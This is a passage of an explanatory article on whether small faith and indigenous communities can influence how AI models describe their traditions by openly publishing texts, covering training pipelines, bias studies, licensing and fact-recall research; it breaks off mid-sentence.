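# Can small communities shape how AI models describe their traditions by publishing open data?

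## How does a community's text get into a model?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their information from the very large amounts of text they are trained on. Developers gather this text, much of it from the public web, into a collection called a corpus. Major religions and widely spoken languages take up much of it. A religious minority, an indigenous people or the speakers of a small language may appear on only a few thousand pages, many of them written by outsiders. The model's description of their tradition (the beliefs, practices, texts, language and history that the community regards as its own) can then lack detail or use outsiders' terms.

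Some communities publish text partly or wholly so that future models will learn from it, a practice called data seeding. In December 2025 the Buddhist Digital Resource Center (BDRC), which keeps a large archive of scanned Tibetan works, began preparing tens of thousands of texts for release into the public domain. It plans to post them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models, and says it hopes commercial AI systems will "train on" them. The project counts as data seeding because of that hope, since a publisher can release text openly without wanting AI trained on it. SuttaCentral, a publisher of early Buddhist texts, has waived its rights in its translations but asks people not to build datasets for generative AI from them. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a study that uses the translations, repeats this request to its readers.

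BDRC has millions of pages and a technical staff, but most small groups have far less. A more typical example, invented here, is a religious community of about twenty thousand people that puts its scriptures online in the original language and in English, with a history and a glossary, all under an open licence. The collection comes to three million tokens, the units of text a model reads, each usually a word or part of one. That is a little over two million words, or about twenty-five books.

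### From the website to the corpus

First, the community's site has to be reached by a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web about once a month and publishes the results for free. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. According to Common Crawl's blog, the Mozilla Foundation looked at 47 language models in 2024 and found that 64% of them used a filtered version of Common Crawl's data.

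No single crawl covers the whole web. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts. Of those pages, 479 million had new addresses, and the crawler had visited the rest, more than three quarters, before. According to Burns (2026), in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, the crawler gives priority to sites that lie few links away from the rest of the web, which puts a new site that hardly anyone links to at a disadvantage. The company that hosts or protects a site may also block AI crawlers by default, without the owner noticing. The crawler also cuts off any file beyond five mebibytes, so a scanned scripture posted as one large PDF may reach the archive incomplete.

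Common Crawl is the most likely route into a model for a community with a website but no contacts at an AI company. Burns, who works for Common Crawl, says, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." That is too strong, because developers also use other sources, and BDRC's plan to post on Hugging Face depends on that.

Developers usually don't disclose what happens next. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception, because its developers released the data and described each step. They started with 104 Common Crawl archives containing 252.6 billion documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Filters for spam, length, odd characters and language cut this to 38.8 billion. The language filter kept only documents containing English text, so it would remove the invented community's scriptures in the original language but might keep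 the translations, the history and the glossary. Other developers do train on many languages. Deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical text, then left 9.7 billion documents.

Not all of the remaining text went into the training run. In a step called mixing, developers decide what share of the training tokens to draw from each source (the mixing ratio), and often from each topic too. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested each one, and used the results to choose the final proportions. The chosen mixture raised science, mathematics and software far above their natural share of the web, which reduced the combined share of the other topics. Web pages supplied 76.1% of the final tokens, from 3.15 billion documents. That is a little over 1% of the number at the start, though a great many of those left out were copies.

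### What one document does to a model

In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a corpus of text. *Gramsci's Nightmare* (Zuckerman, 2025) gives the example that after "the car drove down the", a trained model rates "road" as more likely than "sofa". The model learns this from the sentences in the corpus, not from a rule that someone wrote about cars and roads.

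Suppose the community's history contains the sentence "The fast ends when the eldest woman lights the lamp." The model reads everything up to the last word and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Perhaps "candle" and "fire" come out high and "lamp" gets only 1 in 64. The training program then computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log₂ p(actual next token, given the text before it)

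*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses this same measure, the loss, averaged over all the text. A probability of 1 in 64 gives a loss of 6 bits, and certainty would give a loss of zero. The program calculates how to change each of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, and it moves each one a very small step in that direction. Afterwards, the probability of "lamp" might be 1 in 63. The program then adjusts the same parameters again for the next stretch of text, which might be about tax law or football.

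So one document changes the model's predictions only slightly, and training on later text can undo the change. Other documents about the same fast shift the predictions in the same direction, and their effects add up. Facts also compete for space in the model. Gu and colleagues treat a trained model as a learner with limited capacity, which does best by storing whatever most lowers its average loss across the corpus. Storing a fact that rarely appears lowers that average very little.

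A small community can supply only a tiny share of a model's training text. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained four of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic (written or rewritten by other models). A community that contributed three million tokens would supply about one seven-millionth of that corpus.

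| Body of text | Tokens | Share that 3 million tokens would make up |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 midtraining mix | 100 billion | 1 in 33,000 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining mix | 5.93 trillion | 1 in 2 million |
| K2-Horizon pretraining corpus | 22 trillion | 1 in 7 million |

Unfiltered text is even more plentiful. The version of Common Crawl used in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) contains 240 trillion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues took about 44 days to run 5.5 trillion tokens through their larger model. At that average pace, the model would process the community's entire written heritage in about two seconds.

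The community's text could still have an effect. Even Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up only 0.04% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, and three million tokens is a lot for a single website. Zuckerman, a media scholar who has blogged for some twenty years, found that his blog supplied 400,000 tokens to C4, a widely used corpus made from Common Crawl, and ranked 42,458th among its sites. The community's collection, if it survived the filters, would be more than seven times that size. It might also outweigh everything else online about the community. Whether a model learns a fact at all probably depends more on the collection's share of the whole corpus, while whose vocabulary the model uses seems to depend more on the collection's share of the text on that subject.

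### After pretraining

After pretraining, developers continue training the model to predict the next token on a smaller, curated corpus, a stage called midtraining. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for this stage, and Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the community's texts would have about sixty times the share they had in pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues advise keeping small but valuable sources for midtraining, because they may make no difference among trillions of tokens.

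The difficulty for a community is that the developer picks the midtraining data. The Olmo 3 midtraining mix is mostly mathematics, code, worked reasoning, questions with answers and a selection of better web pages. It has no category for religion or for small cultures. It does include three billion tokens of questions and answers made from Wikipedia, so the model may train again at this stage on information from a Wikipedia article about a community, but probably not on information from the community's own website.

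Post-training comes last and turns a text predictor into an assistant with a set manner and rules. Developers show the model example conversations and reward it for answers or actions that succeed. Little of this material is likely to concern any one small tradition, but it still affects what users see. The K2 Team, for instance, trained its largest model to abstain when it should not give an answer. A model might have learned something about the fast during pretraining but still decline to answer when a user asks about it.

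### Recall, framing and retrieval

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the community, and it correctly answers that the fast ends with the lighting of a lamp. If the assistant hasn't looked anything up, it is drawing on knowledge stored in the model's parameters, which is called factual recall.

Framing covers what the model emphasises, whose terms it uses and what judgement it implies. A model can get the founder's name and every date right and still call the community a sect throughout, or spend most of its answer on a quarrel that interests only outsiders. It can also lack the facts and fill the gap with stereotypes. Zuckerman describes a Kashmiri colleague who asks ChatGPT for openings to stories. It handles London and Paris well. For Srinagar it produces generic details of a poor country, which might satisfy an American reader but would not convince anyone from the city. This is one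 person's experience, not a measurement, but it shows why a community might care about more than how accurately a model answers factual questions.

Finally, retrieval means looking up documents while answering. Many assistants can search the web, and one that finds the community's glossary can quote it correctly even if the model learned nothing about the community in training. Common Crawl treats retrieval as separate from training in its advice to site owners, and publishers can allow one and block the other. Source Library, an online collection of historical texts, welcomes AI search crawlers and assistants that read a page on a user's behalf, but its *AI & Data-Mining Licensing* terms require a separate licence for training.

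The two routes also work at very different speeds. A search tool can find a page soon after somebody posts it. Training includes only what existed when the developer collected the data, which can be long before the model's release. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but its newest Common Crawl pages date from December 2024, and its copy of Wikipedia for pretraining dates from March 2023. If the community corrected its Wikipedia article in the summer of 2023, the correction would be missing from that copy. A good answer from an assistant with web search switched on is therefore no evidence that seeding has worked, because the assistant may only have found the page through search.

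### What developers disclose

The developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do not publish their training data, and neither do most developers who let anyone download their models. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models, excluding closed models, against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Of these entries, 27 had open weights, meaning that the parameters are public but most of the development material is not. Among those 27, 23 met the criterion for stating the size of the data, and one met the criterion for disclosing which public datasets were used. None gave an adequate breakdown of the data by subject area or enough information for others to reproduce it.

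Developers do not reliably disclose more about the training data of newer models. Meta listed the sources and their proportions for its first Llama model but gave no equivalent list for later ones. DeepSeek has stated that it trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens but did not name specific datasets, according to The Decoder's article *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

Most of the evidence about seeding therefore comes from experiments on open models and audits of closed ones. In the experiments, researchers know what the corpus contains or can add to it themselves, so they can establish cause and effect, but often on models much smaller than the ones people use. In audits, researchers question the models people do use and compare the answers, but they can only guess at what those models were trained on. The invented community could download the pretraining data for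 Olmo 3 or K2-Horizon and search it for a sentence from its own glossary, but it can't do this for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

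## What have communities published, and why?

OpenAI counted about 70 million requests about religion to ChatGPT each week, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly; most are about Islam* (2026). Some 22 million were about studying religious texts, and 16 million were about practices and holidays. From September 2025 to September 2026, Islam accounted for about 45% of the requests, Christianity for 34%, Hinduism for 4%, Judaism for 2% and Buddhism for 1%.

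That leaves about 14%, or nearly ten million requests a week, for every other faith and any requests that OpenAI could not assign to one. Tejeda y Moreno (2026) points out in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, written for a Pagan news site, that OpenAI's report does not make clear how the company recognises and counts requests about minority faiths. The invented community of twenty thousand people could not learn from these figures how often anyone asks about it. But if a user has never met a member, the model's answer may be the only description of the community they ever read.

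### How models treat different faiths

In May 2026 the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) released a widely reported set of studies. Its researchers come from four religious universities in the United States: Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). Christianity Daily's *Study finds AI models most favor agnosticism* reported that the consortium tested 14 models and that agnosticism ranked highest, at 70%.

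The researchers' papers don't support that headline. They tested 20 models on religious conversion and 27 on how often they mention religion. Agnosticism was among the least favoured positions. The number 14 appears in Brigham Young University's press release. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) explains that the published results of the test on mentioning religion included 14 of the 27 models.

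For the conversion study, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, had a simulated user tell each model about a lifelong affiliation and a growing attraction to a different one, and ask for its thoughts. They used 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism, which makes 14 × 13 = 182 possible moves and 3,640 answers from the 20 models. GPT 5.4 then scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it), and six people checked a sample of its scores. For each affiliation, the researchers took the average score for joining it and subtracted the average score for leaving it:

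directional preference = average score for joining − average score for leaving

The models tended to encourage people to become agnostics, but they encouraged leaving agnosticism even more. For example, hypothetical scores of 5.0 for joining and 5.6 for leaving would give a preference of −0.6, even though the models encouraged both. The 70% that Christianity Daily reported probably counts only joining.

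On this measure, the models most favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism. All 20 favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, but on nine of the 14 affiliations there was no large majority in either direction. Buddhism was close to neutral on average only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while four of the other models that the researchers examined closely strongly disfavoured it. The Bahá'í average is also misleading, because RNS's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) reports that Grok and Anthropic's models treated the faith negatively. How a small faith is portrayed can therefore depend on which assistant someone uses.

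The answers also show framing. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 brought up failed prophecies and "high-control religious group characteristics", a phrase that critics and former members use but a practising Witness would be unlikely to choose. The warning might still be fair. Israelsen and colleagues say that unequal treatment is not necessarily bias, since religions differ in how much they demand of members and how open they are to newcomers.

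They also suspect that post-training plays a large part. Differences between models, including in how they treated particular religions, accounted for about 36% of the variation in scores, and this seemed to the researchers too much to come from pretraining data alone. If they are right, publishing more text may do little to change this kind of advice. The Witnesses already have plenty of published text, including material in more than a thousand languages on their official website.

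### How often models mention religion

The other study looked at what models leave out. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, collected 343 questions, mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT, about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty, but not directly about religion. The researchers then asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. For the final test, they put 150 of the questions to 27 models. A single mention of a religion, a practice such as prayer or a leader such as an imam earned full credit. The average score was 0.084, or a mention in about one answer in twelve.

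Axios and Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026) published results for several topics:

| Topic | People who expected religion in the answer | Model answers that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Existential or metaphysical questions | 53% | 3% |
| Ethics | 45% | 5% |

Clearly, the models seldom mention religion, but the measured size of the gap between people's expectations and the models' answers is less reliable. Wingate and colleagues chose the 150 questions where this gap was largest, so it would have been smaller on the full set. They also asked people to imagine a conversation between two ordinary people, not one with an AI model, and the typical rating was "maybe".

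Some of the scoring looks doubtful too. One printed example of an omission is an answer to "How old is the universe?" that gives 13.8 billion years without mentioning creation stories. Another is scored as having no religious content, although it suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". The abstract says models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions than for grief, but the published percentages show the opposite.

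The B. H. Roberts Foundation and the Simmons Research Endowment funded both studies. The foundation publishes material on Latter-day Saint history, and its executive director, Josh Coates, co-authored both papers. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints owns BYU and Deseret News. These backers have an interest in AI models treating religion more warmly, and RNS reports that the models "somewhat disfavored" Latter-day Saints. Readers therefore have reason to treat the interpretation with some care, though the consortium has published its methods and findings.

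### How much models know

A model can mention a religion often and politely but still describe it inaccurately. CEFE-AI is also building a 1,300-question test of factual knowledge about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine. Slides from CEFE-AI (2026) report that accuracy does not rise steadily over time. A researcher told Deseret News that each new version of Claude or Grok at first seems less accurate about faith groups than the one before. The consortium had not published that finding when the article appeared, and the slides don't explain the drop. If the finding holds up, a community can't assume that the next model will correct the current one's errors.

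*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested whether models could give Islamic legal rulings according to each of the four main Sunni schools. Islam is a large religion, but the test required models to distinguish neighbouring traditions that an outsider might lump together. GPT-4o was the most accurate, while Gemini and Fanar were better at declining to answer when they should. Every model did worse in Arabic than in English. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers and an enormous written literature, so a community whose scriptures are in a much smaller language has more reason to worry.

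Sometimes a model has learned about a tradition but doesn't use that knowledge unless prompted. *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), a test of 46 models for an evangelical organisation, found that scores on ethical questions changed significantly when the question included a phrase such as "according to Christianity". Adding "according to" and the name of the invented community would help only if the model had already learned something about that community.

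None of these tests covers a group that small. The minority religions in the conversion study each have millions of members, and Israelsen and colleagues leave tribal and folk traditions to future work.

### What text leaves out

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, criticises the habit of treating religion as a "rule book" whose principles can be extracted and put into a model. His comments appear in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an Associated Press report on AI companies that consult religious leaders. He traces the habit to religions based on scripture, mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Using religion this way can favour those traditions and distort others, especially ones whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics.

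The report also quotes OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, as saying ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. If the weights were proportional to population, twenty thousand people would contribute about one part in 400,000 of that average.

Keane's objection is about moral guidance, but it also applies to publishing text as a remedy. A community that teaches mainly through ritual, apprenticeship or song has less to upload than one with scriptures, commentaries and a tradition of written argument, and what it can write down may be a poor guide to what its members do. Suppose the invented community publishes the rule that the eldest woman lights the lamp at the end of the fast. A model could learn the rule without learning that families quarrel every year about who counts as the eldest, or that many members care more about the meal afterwards.

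The community could also publish accounts of these things, such as interviews, memoirs and descriptions of ordinary days. That would answer part of the objection, but it would not help with knowledge that depends on who is speaking, where and to whom, because a training corpus removes text from its setting. The objection is weaker when the aim is modest. If a model gives the wrong founder or confuses two festivals, a short, accurate page contains the information needed to correct the mistake, even though it can't convey the whole religion.

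### What communities have released

Most community archives were set up to help members read the texts or learn the language, not to train AI. AI developers began using them for training later, with or without the founders' approval. BDRC is unusual in saying openly that it hopes AI systems will train on its texts.

**Sefaria**, a nonprofit founded in 2011, runs a free online library of Jewish texts in Hebrew and Aramaic, many with English translations. Anyone can download much of the library in bulk, in formats suited to both software and readers. The licence depends on the text. Many older works are in the public domain, while the well-known Steinsaltz translation of the Talmud has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Dicta, an Israeli nonprofit, trained BEREL, its model of rabbinic Hebrew, partly on Sefaria's texts. It is harder to establish whether the companies behind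 the big AI assistants use the library.

**SuttaCentral** publishes its translations of early Buddhist texts in files that match each short passage of the original with its English version, a format convenient for both students and anyone training a translation system. SuttaCentral asks people not to build AI datasets from the translations, but because it has waived its copyright, it can only rely on their goodwill.

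In **Mozilla Common Voice**, volunteers read sentences aloud in their own languages and check one another's recordings. The project has released the recordings under CC0, a waiver that allows any use. Speakers of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, have contributed more than 2,000 hours. Researchers at Facebook used Common Voice as one of three sources for XLSR-53, a speech model trained on 53 languages. But recordings like these mainly help a model recognise speech, and teach it little about how the speakers live or what they believe.

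The **Digital Archive of Indigenous Language Persistence (DAILP)** publishes handwritten documents in Cherokee with translations and word-by-word analysis, mainly for people learning the language. Ellen Cushman, a Cherokee Nation citizen at Northeastern University, leads the project, and speakers and learners translate the documents together. The explanations would make the archive valuable for AI because they connect Cherokee words to English and to the circumstances in which people wrote them.

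**Te Hiku Media**, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, decided against open release. In 2018 it ran a campaign in which about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days. Te Hiku kept control of the recordings and used them to build its own speech recognition system. Because Te Hiku trained the model itself, there is no doubt that the recordings were used, but outside developers cannot simply download them.

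Of the four projects other than Te Hiku's, Sefaria and SuttaCentral come closest to what the invented community has in mind. Both show that others will reuse well-organised text, but neither measures how much its publication changed what ChatGPT or Claude tells users about Judaism or Buddhism. Both religions also have large literatures outside these sites, so a good answer from either assistant would be hard to credit to the projects.

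### What open release costs

The most obvious drawback of publishing openly is that the community loses control of its material. After a crawler or a researcher has copied an openly licensed collection, the community can take down its website but can't recall the copies, and it can't easily remove the text's effect from a trained model. An ordinary open licence allows one developer to use a prayer to build a translation tool that the community welcomes, and another to use the same prayer to build a chatbot that poses as one of the community's priests.

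Some knowledge should not be public. In many Aboriginal Australian communities, only certain people may see particular images or hear particular songs, depending on their family, gender or ritual standing. Warumungu people in the Northern Territory worked with the scholar Kim Christen on an archive that follows such rules, and this grew into Mukurtu, free software that other communities now use. Local Contexts, an organisation that Christen founded with Jane Anderson, offers labels for material that is, for example, secret or sacred, seasonal, or restricted to women. These labels rely on people choosing to respect them, and a crawler can ignore them and copy the material anyway, so restricted material needs a password or has to stay offline.

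The invented community might face the same problem on a smaller scale. Its history could safely describe the lighting of the lamp, but the words spoken over it might be for members only. A volunteer who scanned everything in the library could publish those words by accident.

Open release also gives the community no claim on the money. A company can train a commercial product on the work of elders and translators and then sell access to their grandchildren. This worry is older than generative AI. The Lakota Language Consortium, a nonprofit with non-Lakota founders, recorded Lakota elders over many years and held the copyright in teaching materials based on the recordings. In 2022 the tribal council of the Standing Rock Sioux voted to banish it. But the case also supports openness, because the consortium's power came from exclusive rights. If the elders had released the recordings under an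 open licence, nobody could have charged the tribe for using them.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about themselves, their lands and their cultures. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out what this requires in the CARE principles. It meant them to complement the FAIR principles, which ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable (compatible with other systems) and reusable. FAIR is about making data easy to use and does not address who gains from the use or who gets to refuse it. The four CARE principles do:

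- **Collective benefit:** the people whom the data concerns should gain from its use as a group.
- **Authority to control:** they should decide how others collect, describe and use it.
- **Responsibility:** those who work with the data should show how their work supports the people it comes from, including their languages and worldviews.
- **Ethics:** the rights and wellbeing of the people should guide decisions for as long as the data exists, including decisions about uses that nobody has yet thought of.

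The CARE principles allow open release, and a community may decide that an accurate public description is itself a collective benefit. But under the principles, a single archivist or helpful outsider should not make that decision alone. The community also has to decide who speaks for it, which is hard. The invented community may have elders who want the scriptures online, younger members who object, and a breakaway congregation that disputes the history.

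Several licences try to make ideas like these enforceable. Te Hiku Media wrote one based on *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori concept of guardianship. Under this licence, Te Hiku looks after the recordings without claiming to own them, and the benefits of using them should go back to the people the recordings came from. Anyone who wants the data has to ask, and permission depends partly on what they plan to use it for.

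The Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria developed the Nwulite Obodo licence with African language datasets in mind. Its name is Igbo for building up a community. The licence has two sets of terms, so that a start-up in Lagos does not face the same conditions as one of the largest companies in the world. Users in African and other developing countries get terms close to those of an ordinary open licence, while those in wealthier countries must also give something back to the community the data came from.

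Both licences address communities' lack of a share in the benefits better than a standard open licence does, but they are hard to enforce. A community has to find out that a developer used its data, which is difficult when developers don't disclose their sources, and then needs the money to go to court. A licence also binds only those who need permission, so where the law allows training on copyrighted text without permission, the terms may have no effect on training.

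Special licence terms can also work against anyone who wants to influence models, because they can keep a community's text from the developers most likely to respect its wishes while doing little to stop the others. Careful developers tend to leave out text with unusual conditions. For example, the Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed text that EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, excludes works whose licences forbid commercial use. Developers who ignore licences may still take the same works from the open web.

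### The case against withholding

If a community withholds its texts, AI models will still learn about it from travel writing, old missionary reports, court cases, hostile websites and whatever else mentions it. They will learn what outsiders wrote without the community's own account to answer it. The same can happen to a whole language, as when a contributor who did not speak Scots wrote a large part of the Scots Wikipedia before other editors noticed in 2020.

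Te Hiku's experience partly supports this argument. OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper, its speech recognition model, lists 1,381 hours of training audio labelled as Māori. People at Te Hiku objected publicly and asked what right OpenAI had to the recordings. Their refusal to release their own collection had not kept the language out of Whisper. It is unclear how much of that audio was Māori, because software assigned the labels and, according to the same paper, most of the audio labelled Welsh was in fact English. A careful collection from native speakers would presumably have been better training data.

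But Te Hiku also benefited from refusing. It built its own working system, it can choose its partners, and the people who gave their voices know who holds the recordings. For a community that mainly wants tools in its own language, refusing may be the better choice if it can find the engineers, though few groups of twenty thousand people can.

A community that mainly wants outsiders to stop misdescribing it is in a different position, because the descriptions come from models it does not control. It also has less to lose from publishing, since it can choose what to include. The history and the glossary explain the community to outsiders and were probably meant for them anyway. The words spoken over the lamp can stay offline, and so can recordings of people who never agreed to appear on the internet. Whether to publish a translation of the scriptures is harder to decide, and members may reasonably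 want to agree on that before anyone uploads it.

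## How many documents does a model need to recall a fact?

Suppose the invented community publishes its history and glossary, and wants models to recall that the fast ends when the eldest woman lights the lamp. One page will rarely be enough. The number of pages needed depends on how large the model is, how much other text it trains on and how clearly the pages state the fact.

### Counting documents

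In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) were among the first to compare what models know with what their training data contains. They took questions from quiz collections, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", and analysed 2.1 terabytes of training text with an entity linker, a program that recognises which people, places and things a text mentions. They counted any document that mentioned both Dante and Florence as relevant to the question. The total estimates the fact's document frequency, the number of documents in a corpus that contain it.

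The estimate is high because many of the documents it counts as relevant don't contain the answer. The researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. Out of ten such documents, only three or four may give the answer.

The largest version of BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training corpus held around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it held around 10,000. Documents that mentioned only Dante or only Florence were a poor substitute for documents that mentioned both. When fewer than five documents mentioned both entities in a question, the number that mentioned just one no longer predicted accuracy. Similarly, a hundred pages that mention the community's fast may do little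 to help a model recall how the fast ends if none of them describes the ending.

Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who answered one set of the questions with the relevant text in front of them did best on the rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained it again from scratch after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on those that had few, because the first model mostly got them wrong anyway. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training overall. That might explain a small general decline, but is unlikely to explain one concentrated in the questions that lost the most documents.

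The researchers extended the trend across the BLOOM models and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, several thousand times as many as BLOOM, to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They thought retrieval was more promising than scaling up.

### Rare facts in larger models

That forecast has turned out too pessimistic for facts in Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles, and distinguished whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can produce the fact when asked.

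In the storage test, the model was given the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. In the recall test, it had to answer four questions without the text. Two ran in the same direction as the article ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two in reverse ("Which band played its first gig there?"). To count as recalling the fact, a model had to answer each of the four questions correctly in most of its attempts.

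GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer at once, and 11–12% when they could reason first. The rarer facts, from the fifth of pages with the fewest visits, were nearly all in storage too but were harder to get out:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
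| Stored facts recalled without reasoning first | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped most with rare facts, adding about 20 points, compared with 11 for popular ones. So a model might correctly finish a sentence copied from the community's history but answer incorrectly when a user asks how the fast ends. The same model might get it right if the user turns on a reasoning mode.

Even a little-read Wikipedia article has an advantage over a page on a small community's website, though, because developers value Wikipedia and often include it as a separate source in training data, and other sites copy it. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on more obscure facts, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, for example, a model has to name the field of a computer scientist whose papers have been cited 10 to 50 times, along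 with one of that person's works, colleagues or employers. The best models got about 22–28% of that level right, and Li suspects that some of those answers were lucky guesses. The invented community's festivals may well be closer in obscurity to this level than to the Wikipedia facts.

Li also compared 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. Newer models did not score measurably better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. This fits the idea that a model can work out a calculation but has to store an arbitrary fact. A community will therefore find it harder to appear in the small models that run on phones than in the largest assistants. Li counted refusals as failures, so the scores for cautious models are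 probably too low.

Newer models have given more accurate answers about Hackergame, an annual hacking competition run by a Chinese university's Linux club, whose challenges have odd titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but made up the titles. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from more than one year. The club's public repository of official solutions may have helped, but participants also write a lot about the contest online, and the models were changing in many other ways.

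Models also look better informed when they answer single questions than they would in a longer conversation. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) had GPT-5 write longer texts and checked the individual claims. GPT-5 scored 0.74–0.88 for factual accuracy on well-known subjects and 0.50–0.63 on rare ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) covers little-known facts with more than one verified answer. The three strongest models gave at least one of those answers about 98% of the time, but a complete answer only about half the time. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5.5% for complete answers. If the community and its breakaway congregation tell the founding story differently, a model may present one version as the only one.

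### Facts in other languages

A community that publishes in its own language would like to know whether a model can recall facts in that language that it learned from English text. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They tested it on the same 1,197 facts in 12 languages and, like Kandpal and colleagues, counted the documents that mentioned both halves of each fact.

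More frequent facts were more likely to be recalled in every language. Across all languages, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of recalling it was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. This means that going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

The researchers then looked for the cutoff in each language that best separated facts the model recalled from facts it did not. Some of the results were:

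| Language | Best cutoff (documents) | Facts the cutoff sorted correctly | Facts recalled despite falling below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Greek | 483 | 84% | 190 |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% | 296 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The model recalled 209 Arabic facts that fell below the cutoff of 3,485 documents, so an Arabic fact does not need that many. These 209 facts account for practically all of the cutoff's errors. The cutoff is so high because the model had learned very few facts in Arabic, and predicting failure nearly every time was usually right. The Spanish cutoff is too low because many names look the same in Spanish and English. A search for a Spanish pair therefore also finds English documents, and the model can reuse what it learned from them. The English cutoff of about 100 is the most informative of the five, though it applies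 to one fairly small model and to questions about things like capitals and citizenship.

Most of the rare facts that the model recalled in other languages had common counterparts in English. Liu and colleagues conclude that some knowledge crosses over, but not much. It did so mainly where the answer was a name from a short list, such as a continent or a religion, which a model can also guess. The lighting of the lamp has no such list of possible answers. If members want a correct answer in their own language, they should state the fact in both that language and English, though a developer that filters for English, as the Olmo 3 team did, will discard the version in their own language.

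### Why recall can stay at zero

The curves so far all rise gradually, but in Gu and colleagues' experiments, recall stayed near zero over a wide range and then rose sharply.

The researchers invented people, gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and wrote these details into short biographies in varied wording. They mixed the biographies into ordinary web text and trained models on it from scratch. Because the people did not exist, a model could have learned about them only from the biographies. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it continued with exactly the right words.

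A model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies. When these supplied 10%, 20% or 30% of the training tokens, the model recalled almost none of the details. At 40% it recalled about 80%. A smaller model, with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies, began to improve at about 30%:

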